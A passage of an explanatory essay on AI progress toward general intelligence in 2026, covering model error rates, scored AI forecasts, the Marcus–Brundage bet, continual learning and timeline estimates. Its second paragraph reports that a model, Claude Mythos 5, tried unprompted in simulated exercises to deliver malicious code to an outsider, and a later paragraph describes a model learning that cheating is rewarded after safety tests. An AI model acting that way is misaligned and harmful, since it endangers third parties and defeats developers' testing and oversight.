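GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong about 2.2% of the time, and a vote among its answers would barely help because it fails nearly the same questions every time. A small group of ordinary people could therefore almost match it, provided they didn't tend to get the same questions wrong. A vote among several different models would help less than one might expect, since 15 of 18 models failed the same spatial question.

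People also do harm when a situation encourages it. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) obeyed instructions to give a stranger what looked like electric shocks of the highest strength. This result is only superficially similar to the 60% of AISI's simulated exercises in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The experimenter told Milgram's volunteers to continue, but nobody told Mythos 5 to attack an outsider. Some volunteers also suspected that the shocks were fake, and a 2020 reanalysis of Milgram's records by Gina Perry and colleagues found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Mythos 5, by contrast, continued despite evidence that its target was real.

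### How earlier predictions turned out

Past predictions give some idea of which of these arguments to trust. *2025 in AI predictions* scores many forecasts, including two in the table below, one by Elon Musk and one by Aidan McLau, who posts about AI. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence has scored its own predictions. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on what forecasters expected a week before the proof.

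| Date | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| June 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind: developers will largely eliminate hallucination by 2025 | Wrong; in November 2025, nearly all models on AA-Omniscience gave more wrong answers than right ones |
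| 2024 | Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Mostly false |
| November 2024 | The mathematician Terence Tao: FrontierMath problems will resist AI for at least several years | AI had nearly solved an even harder tier within 22 months |
| Late 2024 | McLau: 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | False, though Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in 2026 |
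| 2025 | Marcus: no single system will do more than four of ten set tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct by his own count, which was still zero in September 2026 |
| January 2026 | Planned Obsolescence: AI won't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 | The author at first judged it wrong, then found the case more ambiguous |
| November 2026 | Forecasters: AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035 | Wrong within a week |

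These examples aren't a random sample, and striking mistakes are easier to find than dull successes. Still, sceptics have done badly when predicting that AI would not soon solve a problem with a checkable answer, and better when predicting that models would remain unreliable. Marcus was confident enough to offer Musk a bet against Musk's forecast, and Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reports that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

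Some experts have learned to be cautious about ruling out advances in AI. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure, and heard about the proof the next morning.

### Huang, Marcus and the ten tasks

Jensen Huang declared on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, having made a similar claim in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him then when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI already existed by that standard, and noted that the company wouldn't have to keep its value (Fortune, 2026). He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World.

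In September, Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*) and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He clearly did, since The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that the model had been trained on Nvidia's chips. Nobody could test the claim without a definition, though Huang's incentive doesn't make it false. ARC Prize, whose benchmark had impressed so many people, said that it was not claiming AGI.

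Roytburg (2026) describes a more modest test in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of changing his criteria for AGI. Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition, which is based on a well-educated adult, but now points to ten tasks from a bet, some of which few people could do. Forrester's own standard is much lower and requires little generality. It counts a system as "competent" AGI if it works effectively within one domain under close supervision.

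The bet dates from 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without inventing anything
- answer questions about a new novel reliably
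- write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably from an ordinary description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays in the same way
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries in the same way
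- convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. If this were an ordinary wager, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17% chance.

The first six tasks need the abilities of ordinary adults or experts. Even if AI did all six, it would also have to do two of the last four. Converting proofs looks achievable after Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, although the judges may require success on all 20 papers. Brundage would then need a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, and the Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify because Alpöge guided it.

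Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They did not agree that fewer successes would disprove it, so a win for Marcus in 2027 wouldn't settle whether AGI existed. Five of the tasks reflect hallucination or brittle reasoning, because they forbid invention or demand reliable work. None of the ten tests whether the system pursues the aims people gave it.

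### Learning that lasts

Language models mostly lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games during a session, but as Forrester puts it, the learning "dies with the run". In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Early results suggested that they struggle to improve.

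In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the instructions become. An agent that saves notes to a file has the same difficulty, because notes can preserve a fact or a rule but are a poor way to preserve a skill that takes practice.

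Developers can't simply keep training a model on its conversations. New training tends to overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and Gekhman and colleagues found that training on new facts can increase hallucination. Training a model on its own unchecked answers would also reinforce some of its false claims.

On the Hendrycks scorecard, the lack of lasting learning is a larger gap than hallucination, since memory storage is worth ten points and avoiding hallucination four. It is also a different kind of gap, because a model that hallucinates or slips often has the ability to do better, while the ability to learn lastingly is largely absent. Under economic definitions of general intelligence, the size of the gap depends on the job, since a translator needs less new knowledge each week than an engineer who works on one company's code for years. Systems have come far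 in mathematics without continual learning, and new versions arrive every few months with fresh training, which partly makes up for the lack of it.

Continual learning would help with some of the other failures. A model that retained corrections might stop getting the same easy question wrong every time. But it would still have no basis for stating a birthday it had never seen, and it might become more misaligned. It could learn after its safety tests that cheating is rewarded, so developers would have to keep testing it. The lack of continual learning is the largest gap under definitions based on the human mind, but filling it safely depends on progress against the other failures.

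### Current forecasts

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts how, in 2025, many experts predicted a later arrival for AGI than they had a year before, and then changed their minds again. Karpathy, for example, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now has one of the shortest forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Legg puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Demis Hassabis,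 who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Suleyman, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and suggests testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

Sceptics expect general intelligence to take longer, though some of their estimates predate the latest results. LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI might take a decade, and Karpathy gave a similar figure a year later. Patel, who regards continual learning as the main bottleneck, said in 2025 that AI had an even chance of learning on the job as well as a person by 2032. Halperin expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard.

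Halperin also uses real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to judge whether investors expect AGI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so by his rule of thumb each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, but that Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres and saw little effect from GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon, but weaker evidence about AI's abilities, since investors may be as bad at predicting those as the people who expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

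The forecasters with the shortest timelines don't treat hallucination or brittle reasoning as permanent limits. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on its estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which AI can do while still making mistakes that researchers catch. In its earlier forecasts, the project accounted for reliability by considering how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time. A system with obvious weak points would fail Legg's test, so his 65% estimate implies that he thinks developers could remove them within about a year. In 2025, however, Hassabis described inconsistency as an obstacle and said that ordinary users shouldn't be able to find trivial flaws easily in a generally intelligent system.

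Value misalignment affects these forecasts mainly through how people respond to it. On the day of Huang's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web reports that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. If he is right, misalignment could delay AGI.
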